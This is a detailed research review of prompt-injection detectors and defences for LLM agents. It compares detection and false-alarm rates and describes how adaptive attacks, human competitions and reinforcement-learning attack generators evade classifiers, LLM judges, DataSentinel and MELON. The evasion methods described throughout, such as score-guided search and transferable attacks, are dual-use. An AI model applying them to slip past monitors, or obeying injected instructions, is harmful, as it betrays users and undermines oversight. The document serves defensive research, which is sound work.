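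Detectors differed more on other goals. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, while the Qwen judge caught 1%. On one group of code attacks, Sheltron caught 16% and the Qwen judge caught 61%. The Qwen judge's prompt may partly explain its 1% rate, because it covered only actions or tasks the user hadn't requested. An instruction to give the requested answer in a different format may not seem like either.

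The two judges did better on the agent benchmarks, where they caught 54–78% of the injections. The best dedicated detectors still caught more, although the judges are far larger, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The Llama judge cannot have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark was released.

A judge's performance also depends heavily on its instructions. Fomin tried four prompts with the same Llama model, which caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections depending on the prompt. The most sensitive prompt told the model to act as a security analyst, but it also flagged 18.9% of benign inputs. Showing a judge three examples gave a more usable result, with 46.0% detection and 3.5% false positives.

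Giving a small classifier the user's request made it less accurate in the one case Liu tested. With the request included, Sheltron caught 9.0% of AgentDojo's attacks instead of 20.1%, and its false alarms on clean τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the result may show only that the extra input was unfamiliar.

Zhang and colleagues compared detectors by type of attack, using 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs that they generated from templates and then checked. Over half of the attacks were hidden in complex material such as long web pages or quoted email threads. The table shows the share of each type of attack that a detector missed and the share of harmless inputs it flagged.

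| Detector | Hidden in complex material | Tool misuse | Data theft | Direct override | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 65.1% | 52.4% | 70.7% | 76.9% | 26.7% |
| DeBERTa | 36.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 7.7% | 32.8% |
| AlignSentinel | 59.6% | 21.4% | 29.3% | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.6% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.7% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
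| SCOUT | 9.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate single detector, but it missed about a fifth of the tool-misuse attacks, all of which DeBERTa caught. DeBERTa also flagged a third of the harmless inputs, so some of its advantage may come from flagging more inputs of every kind. AlignSentinel missed 44% of the attacks overall, compared with 2–3% in its developers' own tests. Zhang and colleagues had retrained it on a different collection of mostly short, simple documents, so this is another case of a detector doing badly on unfamiliar material.

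Their own system, SCOUT, is designed to use each detector where it works best. For each new input, it looks up how the cheaper detectors handled similar inputs in the past and lets those likely to be right vote. If the vote is too close, SCOUT usually passes the input to GPT-4o as the judge. SCOUT missed 6.3% of the attacks, about half as many as GPT-4o alone, and took 40% less time, but its false-positive rate was 7.2%, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o. In tests with the same settings on three other benchmarks, each with two different judges, SCOUT missed fewer attacks than the judge alone in five of the six comparisons.

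Zhang and colleagues gave the 16 attacks that SCOUT missed to a small Qwen agent with simulated tools, and it carried out all of them. With no detector, it carried out 252 of the 255 attacks. The model's own resistance therefore added almost no protection, though a model trained to resist injection would add more.

### Lower false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high for a company that screens all the traffic to its model. Much of that traffic is ordinary chat, and users are unlikely to attack themselves, so nearly every flag on a chat message is a mistake. The researchers tested Meta's Prompt Guard 1 on about 24,000 inputs. At the default threshold, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of clean inputs, a false-positive rate they doubt any provider would accept. At a 1% false-positive rate,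 it caught 12.8% of attacks, although Meta had reported 71% at that rate in its own tests.

Their detector, also called PromptShield, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. It caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. The best earlier detector in the comparison caught 20.4% at 1% and 9.4% at 0.1%. At a lower false-positive rate, PromptShield misses more attacks, but each alarm is more likely to be real. If one input in 1,000 is injected, about 40% of its alarms are real at the 0.1% rate and about 9% at the 1% rate.

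PromptShield's AUC of 0.998 gives little indication of how much its detection rate falls when few false positives are allowed. A DeBERTa model trained on the same examples had an only slightly lower AUC of 0.976, but it caught just 43.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. That was still twice as many as the best earlier detector caught, so the training data explains part of PromptShield's lead and the larger model explains much of the rest.

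The comparison probably makes PromptShield look better than it is. Its training and test inputs come from different datasets and use different override phrases, but many of the attacks in both follow the same four templates. The test also leaves out tool calls, so these rates may not hold for agents. InjecGuard, the earlier version of PIGuard, scored 20.4% on this test, far below PIGuard's result on BIPIA.

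Operators can reduce false alarms without training a new detector. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Removing markup from READMEs and telling Sheltron that a text was a tool result also cut false alarms. But these changes helped much less at strict thresholds. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

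An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the inputs it will apply to. Liu's and Jacob's studies both used the test data to choose a threshold, which favours the detectors, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they should have used separate data. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, so a threshold that works well on one source of text may be far too strict or too lax on another.

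AgentDojo and τ-bench are simulations, and real web pages and tool responses are messier, so error rates in deployment could be higher or lower. The attack texts are mostly public, so developers can train on them, knowingly or not. Because the attacks were static, the detection rates are upper bounds, but the false-positive rates on clean outputs don't depend on the attacker.

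## What happens when attackers adapt to the detector?

When researchers let attackers revise their texts to get past a detector, most detectors stopped far fewer attacks than they did in tests with fixed texts, and some made almost no difference.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. Fourteen researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

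### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds an optimised prompt to stop jailbreaks. Another three (StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers) train the model to resist attacks. Four (Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are detectors. The last two, DataSentinel and MELON, look for an injection's effect on a model, with a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

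Every attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored how well it worked against the defended system, and revised it. Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes in wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for high scores. LLM-guided search shows a language model the earlier attempts with their scores and asks for better ones. In the fourth method, people write the attacks. For each defence, the researchers used the methods they expected to work best. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because a program can raise its score without achieving the attacker's goal.

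These methods need different levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back, which may be only the final output or may include numbers such as a detector's confidence.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle for cryptography, that the designer should assume the attacker knows how the system works. They accept that a defence can be secure, as encryption is, because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, but they don't count a defence as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in 24 hours. This is a reasonable standard for security, but it leaves open part of the question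 of whether attack is easier than detection, since a defence could fail the test and still make attacks take much more computing power.

### Results against the detectors

The researchers tested most of the injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and office environments. An LLM-guided search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario, and received the detector's verdict and confidence score. In the table, "static" means AgentDojo's standard attack template, and "adaptive" means the search found at least one attack that worked. The second column shows the share of AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

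| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
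| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who ran only that test could not have learned whether a defence helped. On MetaSecAlign 70B, the static attack succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 4% against prompt sandwiching, but the adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time against either defence.

Prompt Guard reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini from 100% with no defence to 94%, but did not reduce it on GPT-5 Mini. With Protect AI's detector, the rate on GPT-5 Mini was 81%, higher than the 75% for the undefended model, but the researchers left out some scenarios for this detector, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

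PIGuard did best, but with it running, Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. This is consistent with Zhuowen Liu's finding that PIGuard's false alarms would have stopped more than half of AgentDojo's tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their small advantage if operators tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate. PIGuard's poor result in Liu's test at a 1% false-positive rate supports that doubt.

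The researchers note that many of the successful attack texts were neither obviously harmful nor clearly meant to override the user, so a detector could not flag them without also flagging more clean text. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

The defences that train the model did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case the researchers tested.

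### People compared with automated search

More than 500 people took part in the human study, an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants wrote and submitted a text, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was running.

The researchers could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people because hundreds could try the same scenario independently, but the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

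The success rate per submission was much lower. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning when there was no defence, and 0.4% worked with MELON running. But the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with Prompt Guard running. A detector that only blocks text can't plausibly make an attack easier, so the participants probably behaved differently in the two challenges. The competition paid more for shorter attacks, so some people presumably kept submitting variations after they succeeded. These rates are a poor measure of how much each defence helps.

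### Detectors that rely on a secret

DataSentinel is a version of known-answer detection, in which a detection model *g* receives an instruction *d* to repeat a random key *k* and ignore the text that follows. The detector flags data *x* if *k* is missing from the output *g*(*d* ⊕ *x*).

An ordinary model makes two kinds of error on this test. It may fail to repeat the key when the text is clean, which causes a false alarm, or repeat the key despite an injection, which lets the attack through. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that known-answer detection flagged up to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of attacks that a program had optimised.

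DataSentinel deliberately makes *g* easier to hijack, so that an injection is more likely to stop it from repeating the key. Its training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated attacker optimises contaminated text *x̃* to pass the check and also make the application's own model perform the injected task. Then the developers adjust *g* to reduce

−ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d* ⊕ *x̃*)) + β ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d* ⊕ *x*))

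averaged over many examples. The loss ℓ is small when *g* is likely to output the key and large when it isn't. Reducing the first term therefore makes *g* lose the key on contaminated text, and reducing the second makes it return the key on clean text. The number β sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Because the steps repeat, *g* keeps training on attacks aimed at its latest version. This is called a minimax problem, since one side minimises what the other maximises.

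Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 contaminated texts from nine existing attacks. It missed at most 7% of the texts from any one attack and flagged almost no clean text. They also tested three adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew everything about the detector except the key. DataSentinel still worked well when the injected task differed from the target task. It was less effective when the tasks were the same, for example when the application filters spam and the attacker wants a spam message labelled as harmless. The attacker can then change the answer without adding an instruction, so there may be nothing to distract the detector's model.

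DataSentinel's original tests against adaptive attacks were unusually careful, but the attacks weren't strong enough. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to craft attacks that made a model meant to judge a text's sentiment look for spam instead, and a model meant to look for spam judge sentiment. The attacks got past DataSentinel every time, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The test was narrow, covering only these two simple tasks.

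*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a structural weakness in the whole method. The key and the untrusted text share one prompt, so a correct key in the output doesn't prove that the text is clean. The attacker in the paper knew the wording of the detection instruction but not the key, had no access to the model's parameters, and used no optimisation. DataSentinel caught less than 13% of these attacks for six of the seven injected tasks, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which its developers had used in training.

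Choudhary and colleagues also compared DataSentinel with the same model before its special training. The training improved detection of existing attacks by only about 1% and reduced detection of the new attack by up to 88%. The developers had deliberately made the model easier to hijack, and this attacker could exploit that weakness.

### Running the agent twice

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that doesn't require training a model. It runs the agent a second time on the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that normally requires no tools. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool output and not from the user. Suppose the user asks for a summary of their email, and a garden centre's newsletter contains an instruction to add "buy tulips" to the calendar. If the agent adds the entry in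 both runs, MELON raises an alarm.

The second run leaves out the user's request, so the agent may call tools in a different order. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the second run and compares each new call in the first run with all of them. Raising an alarm whenever the second run calls a tool would be simpler, but it would interrupt the user even when the injection had no effect on the first run. A user who asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a document will probably also set off MELON's alarm, because those instructions are present in the second run too.

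On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a version of MELON that also strengthens the prompt reduced the attack success rate to 0.32%. In adaptive attacks with Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it was given the paper and the implementation.

### Deceptive pop-ups on web pages

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for two kinds of agent that read web pages as images. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot and chooses where to click. A browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons, links and fields.

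The attack is a pop-up with an ordinary-looking message, such as a request to sign in again. Its button starts a download or leads to a page that asks for a password or a permission, and the destination isn't visible in the screenshot. An attack counts as successful if the agent downloads the file, types something into the sign-in page or grants the permission before the defence intervenes. There are 180 pages with these pop-ups for each kind of agent, built from ten websites, six pop-ups and three goals.

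The defences fall into three classes. Content detectors examine the page, action guards check whether the agent's next action fits the user's task, and prompt defences add warnings or examples to the agent's instructions. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including any prompts it uses, but not its parameters. A language model revises the pop-up using feedback from the defended agent, for at most ten rounds per page. Both agents run on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

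The table shows attack success rates for one typical detector and the three defences that did best against the fixed pop-ups.

| Defence | Class | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer agent, fixed | Computer agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B | Detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Action guard | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
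| In-Context Defense | Prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Across all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. But most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, which succeeded about 81% of the time on browser agents and 78% on computer agents. Adaptation mattered most against the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard had stopped most of the fixed attacks, largely because its image-complexity check flagged plain-looking pages. Ten rounds of revising the attack removed most of that protection.

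Zhang and colleagues then showed the pages that had worked on Qwen to two agents that had the same defences but that the attacker had never queried. On browser agents, the pages succeeded 84.1% of the time with Gemma-4-12B and 94.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. On computer agents, the rates were 92.2% and 83.9%. An attacker can therefore practise on one agent and attack another. It is less clear how much the practice helped, since the fixed pop-ups might also have worked well on these agents.

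The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack on the original pages, but its false alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer agents and 76.7% for browser agents. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A genuine sign-in notice can look exactly like a fraudulent one in a screenshot, so a detector that sees only the screenshot has the same problem as one that reads the timber supplier's email. The attacker didn't get to revise the pop-ups after the retraining, so the 0% attack success rate may not hold against new versions.

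### Did the attackers have unrealistic advantages?

The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an operator would rarely show an attacker. With the score, an attacker can see whether a failed text came closer to passing than the last one. This advantage is realistic for Protect AI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard, because anyone can download them and see their scores. Model Armor is proprietary, so the 90% attack success rate against it may overstate what an outsider could achieve. The people in the competition broke every scenario in the comparison without scores, though they could watch the agent respond.

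The effect of feedback is hard to separate from the effect of making more attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let a language model attack other models over 15 rounds and see their earlier responses. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first round and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time without any feedback. A fairer test would compare 15 attacks revised using feedback with 15 that the attacker wrote in advance.

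The budgets were also large, at up to 800 queries per scenario, though most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 21 to 46 with a detector, depending on which of the four was used. The detectors therefore slowed successful searches by a factor of about two to four. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues needed no search, and the web attacker had only ten rounds. Even 21 attempts could be too many for an attacker who has to email each one to a company that investigates its alarms.

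Finally, the models tested are no longer the latest. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B failed in nearly every scenario, but GPT-5 Mini was already harder to break in 2025. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also give high success rates against it, but they didn't test this. Jain and colleagues used newer models and found that, on average, attacks succeeded within 15 rounds 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4. Rates varied widely between scenarios. In one, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

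An attack that gets past the detector is less likely to work on a stronger model. A stronger model doesn't make the detector better at recognising attacks, although it may leave the attacker with fewer wordings that work. The success rates above 90% are therefore probably out of date for the best current systems, but there is less reason to think small classifiers have become hard to evade.

Nasr and colleagues still describe detectors as easy to deploy and, as part of a broader defence, useful against some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results with static attacks suggest that this benefit depends on the product. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the success rate of the standard attack template from 30% to 0% and Protect AI cut it to 15%, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor only cut it to 26% and 28%.

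## How much work does a successful attack take?

In the large public competitions, people made on average about 30 to 120 attempts for each attack that worked. The number varied widely between participants, and many of the successful attacks were versions of the same few.

The earliest large collections of attacks came from games. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which each player wrote a prompt to guard a pretend bank account and tried to break into other players' accounts. Players made 563,349 attacks, of which 294,680 were distinct, against 118,377 defences. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, participants tried to make a model abandon its task and output a set phrase. In both games, people typed their attacks straight into the prompt, so these collections are evidence about direct injection.

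Microsoft researchers and others then organised a competition on indirect injection, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants wrote an email to a simulated assistant that was answering a user's request, such as to summarise recent messages. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, get past a defence, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The defences were Spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifier, an LLM judge, a detector called TaskTracker that reads a model's activations, and all four together. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned which steps each email had completed, but they couldn't see the assistant's reply.

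The table compares the first phase of LLMail-Inject with two competitions run by Gray Swan.

| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, agent red-teaming, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 29 |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 31 |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase, winter 2024–25 | 621 | 370,724 | about 3,000 | about 120 |

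Only LLMail-Inject required attacks to get past detectors, which probably explains much of the difference, though the models and goals differed too. Many of the successes in the spring 2025 competition were direct attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that these worked in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks. The effort required also varies widely by model. In the late 2025 competition, participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5.

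The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated the indirect-injection competition several times in 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on agents as companies deploy them. The bounty is closer to what an attacker faces than the late 2025 competition, for which the organisers had asked companies to switch off their external filters.

### Failing at the detector or at the model

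LLMail-Inject recorded what the assistant did with every email it retrieved, even when a detector had flagged the email. This makes it possible to separate the two ways an attack can fail. Of about 371,000 emails in the first phase:

- about 9,000 never reached the assistant
- 183,000 set off a detector
- 173,000 raised no alarm, but the assistant didn't call its email tool
- 4,000 raised no alarm and made the assistant call the tool, but with the wrong address or message
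- 3,000 succeeded.

About half of the retrieved emails therefore got past the defence, but only 1.7% of those achieved the goal. Among the flagged emails, 11.7% would have achieved it, about seven times the rate. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between evading detection and hijacking the model. The comparison probably exaggerates this trade-off, because some unflagged emails may have been harmless tests and others presumably came from levels protected only by Spotlighting, which weakens attacks but never flags them.

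About 24,400 emails, or one in 15, would have worked without the detectors. The detectors stopped 88% of these, so each success took about eight times as many attempts. Detection did better here than in most of the adaptive tests in the previous section, perhaps because participants couldn't see a detector's confidence score or run a program that used it.

The amount of extra work depended on the defence. Teams that eventually succeeded sent an average of 89 emails before first beating the classifier, 159 before beating TaskTracker and 506 before beating the LLM judge. These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, and their standard deviations are larger than the averages, so a few teams must have needed far more attempts than most. Against the classifier, teams needed an average of 157 attempts in the simplest email set-up but only 46 to 55 in each of the others, probably because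 they reused what had worked in the first.

In the set-up where the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier on GPT-4o-mini, 32% beat the judge, and 17% beat all the defences together. When the organisers later ran the judge on the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, it caught 99.4% of them. Teams could still beat such a detector because each could send hundreds of emails and needed only one to work.

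The organisers then strengthened the defences and reopened the competition five weeks after the first phase ended. They updated the classifier, improved the judge's prompt, and added a filter that blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, among other changes. Participants sent another 90,916 emails, and none beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. It isn't possible to tell which change mattered most, but the defenders clearly gained from having seen the first round of attacks.

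### A small group of attackers, and attacks that travel

In the late 2025 competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. The 50 participants with the most successes also had about 88% of all successes. If the two groups were mostly the same people, they succeeded more because they tried more, not because each attempt was more likely to work.

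*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* identifies five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single skilled attacker can therefore save many others much of the work of writing their own attacks, provided that the attack becomes public or goes on sale.

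How well an attack works on other models depends on which model it first broke. The organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak model succeeds quickly, but the resulting attacks are of little use against a strong one. A success against Opus takes about 200 attempts, but that effort is more useful because the attack will often work on other models too.

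The transfer rates are probably somewhat inflated, because participants could switch models freely and may have developed an attack on several models before it broke Opus. Many attacks also failed when the organisers re-ran them on the same model they had broken, so an attacker who needs a dependable attack has to test it several times.

Attacks from LLMail-Inject also worked on models that weren't in the competition. They made GPT-4o call the email tool 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47%, MetaSecAlign 70B 32%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning 22.8%. MetaSecAlign had followed fewer than 5% of the attacks in older benchmarks. Human-written attacks that resemble ordinary office email were evidently more effective against it than the templates in those benchmarks.

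### Thousands of successes, a few techniques

Developers also use programs to find attacks, then retrain their agents to resist them. Two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, use reinforcement learning. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%.

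The researchers then retrained the model on each program's successful attacks and tested it on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that were not part of the training, one with fixed texts and two that searched for a working text over about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the result for whichever attack did best. It covers two ways of retraining: reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and imitation, which trains it to copy correct actions. The third program, PIPETTE, is the researchers' own.

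| Model | Attack program | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 71% | 8,299 | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25% | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
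| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27% | 1,783 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41% | 2,112 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its collection produced the less resistant agent in three of the four comparisons. Two of those three gaps are only one or two tasks, so the evidence that the larger collection did worse is mainly the gap between 19 and 11 tasks. With 40 tasks, even that gap could be partly chance. The results for PIPETTE are stronger evidence that the contents of a collection matter, because its collection was the largest on both models and produced the most resistant agent every time. A larger collection is therefore not harmful in itself.

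He and colleagues think the difference lies in how many techniques each collection covers. If a program discovers that an agent will obey an injection that falsely says the user's task is finished, the easiest way to earn more rewards is to repeat that claim in task after task. PISmith and RL-Hammer both reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could increase this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist one false claim but remain vulnerable to other techniques.

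PIPETTE tries to measure variety of technique directly. A language model writes a short description of how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The software turns the descriptions into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix *X*. It then looks for a small set of basic techniques *D*, 32 in these tests, and a matrix *Γ* that records how much of each technique appears in each attack, by minimising

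½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + α‖*Γ*‖₁

The first term is small when combinations of the basic techniques reproduce the descriptions well. The second is small when each attack uses only a few of them, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Another language model then scores how completely the known techniques explain a new attack, from 0 to 1. PIPETTE adds a bonus of 1 minus this score for each successful attack, so a reworded version of an old attack gets almost no bonus. The software rebuilds the set of known techniques every 25 training steps, which stops the program from finding one new technique and then just repeating it.

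By the same measure, the techniques that RL-Hammer found on Qwen3-4B explained a set of unseen attacks less well than PIPETTE's did. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 early in training, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. But the unseen attacks were all of one kind, and nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement. The programs also sampled attacks differently, and He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker results.

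Human attackers repeat themselves too. In Tensor Trust, players saw the attacks made on their own accounts and copied the best ones, so a few tricks spread through the game one after another. Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 successful attacks into 16 strategies. Abdelnabi and colleagues found 12 families among the successful attacks in their second phase, and the late 2025 competition's organisers settled on 27 strategies. These numbers depend on how finely the researchers divided the categories, but there are far fewer strategies than the hundreds of thousands of attempts. The organisers of the late 2025 competition removed only exact copies, which doesn't solve the problem of repetition.

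A count of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has tested an agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested and how the agent performed against an attacker allowed hundreds of attempts.

The same repetition may also weaken detectors, although He and colleagues retrained only agents. A classifier trained on 7,000 versions of one technique might learn little more than its typical wording. LLMail-Inject offers some indirect support for this. Its second phase blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks, so participants had to write something different. The original Prompt Shield classifier, which relied more on the text itself than the other detectors did, caught 60% of the tool-triggering attacks from the first phase and 42% of those from the second.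 The LLM judge's rate fell only from 99.4% to 96.5%, and TaskTracker's rose.

### What each side pays

Attack studies usually count queries and seldom report the money or computing time spent. The training settings He and colleagues list imply that RL-Hammer made about 32,000 attempts in its run against Qwen3-4B and PISmith about 16,000. That is roughly seven attempts per successful attack for RL-Hammer and two for PISmith, but many of those attacks were near-copies and the target had no added defence. He and colleagues report using Nvidia A100 processors but don't give the hours or the price.

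A search against one task can also take little computing power. One of the two search attacks in the PIPETTE study wrote its injections with a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Within 248 attempts per task, it hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 37 of the 40 tasks. After the model was retrained with PIPETTE, the attack succeeded on 4. The researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on another model, so an average task would be harder. An agent running on Qwen3-4B takes about 4 to 8 seconds to finish a task, so 250 attempts would take 15 to 32 minutes. The attacker would also have to run the models that write and score the injections.

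Writing attacks may require no search if someone has already described the techniques. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a summary of the 12 families and had it write 500 new injections, with no feedback on which ones worked. With no detector in place, 90 of them (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2.

Prize money gives a very rough estimate of what human attackers' work costs. The spring 2025 competition paid $171,800 for 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 each, and the late 2025 competition paid $40,000 for 8,648, or less than $5 each. These figures understate the cost because most participants presumably earned little or nothing for their time. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest working attack in each of their challenges, which is perhaps closer to the price of a good attack.

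The defender has to repeat its work for every input the agent reads. The table gives He and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, against five kinds of static attack. The times are the lowest and highest averages across the benchmark's four environments.

| Defence | Seconds per clean task | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
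| None | 3.5–7.7 | 62% | 44% | 33% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.2–8.8 | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| PIGuard | 4.8–9.2 | 64% | 34% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 15.5–43.8 | 58% | 36% | 23% |
| MELON | 8.9–21.2 | 55% | 38% | 4% |
| Retraining with PIPETTE | 3.5–8.3 | 65% | 58% | 0.5% |

The two small classifiers add about a second per task, while DataSentinel makes the agent three to ten times slower. These delays matter less than the tasks lost under attack. The software discards any flagged tool output entirely, so an agent with Prompt Guard finishes fewer tasks under attack than one with no defence.

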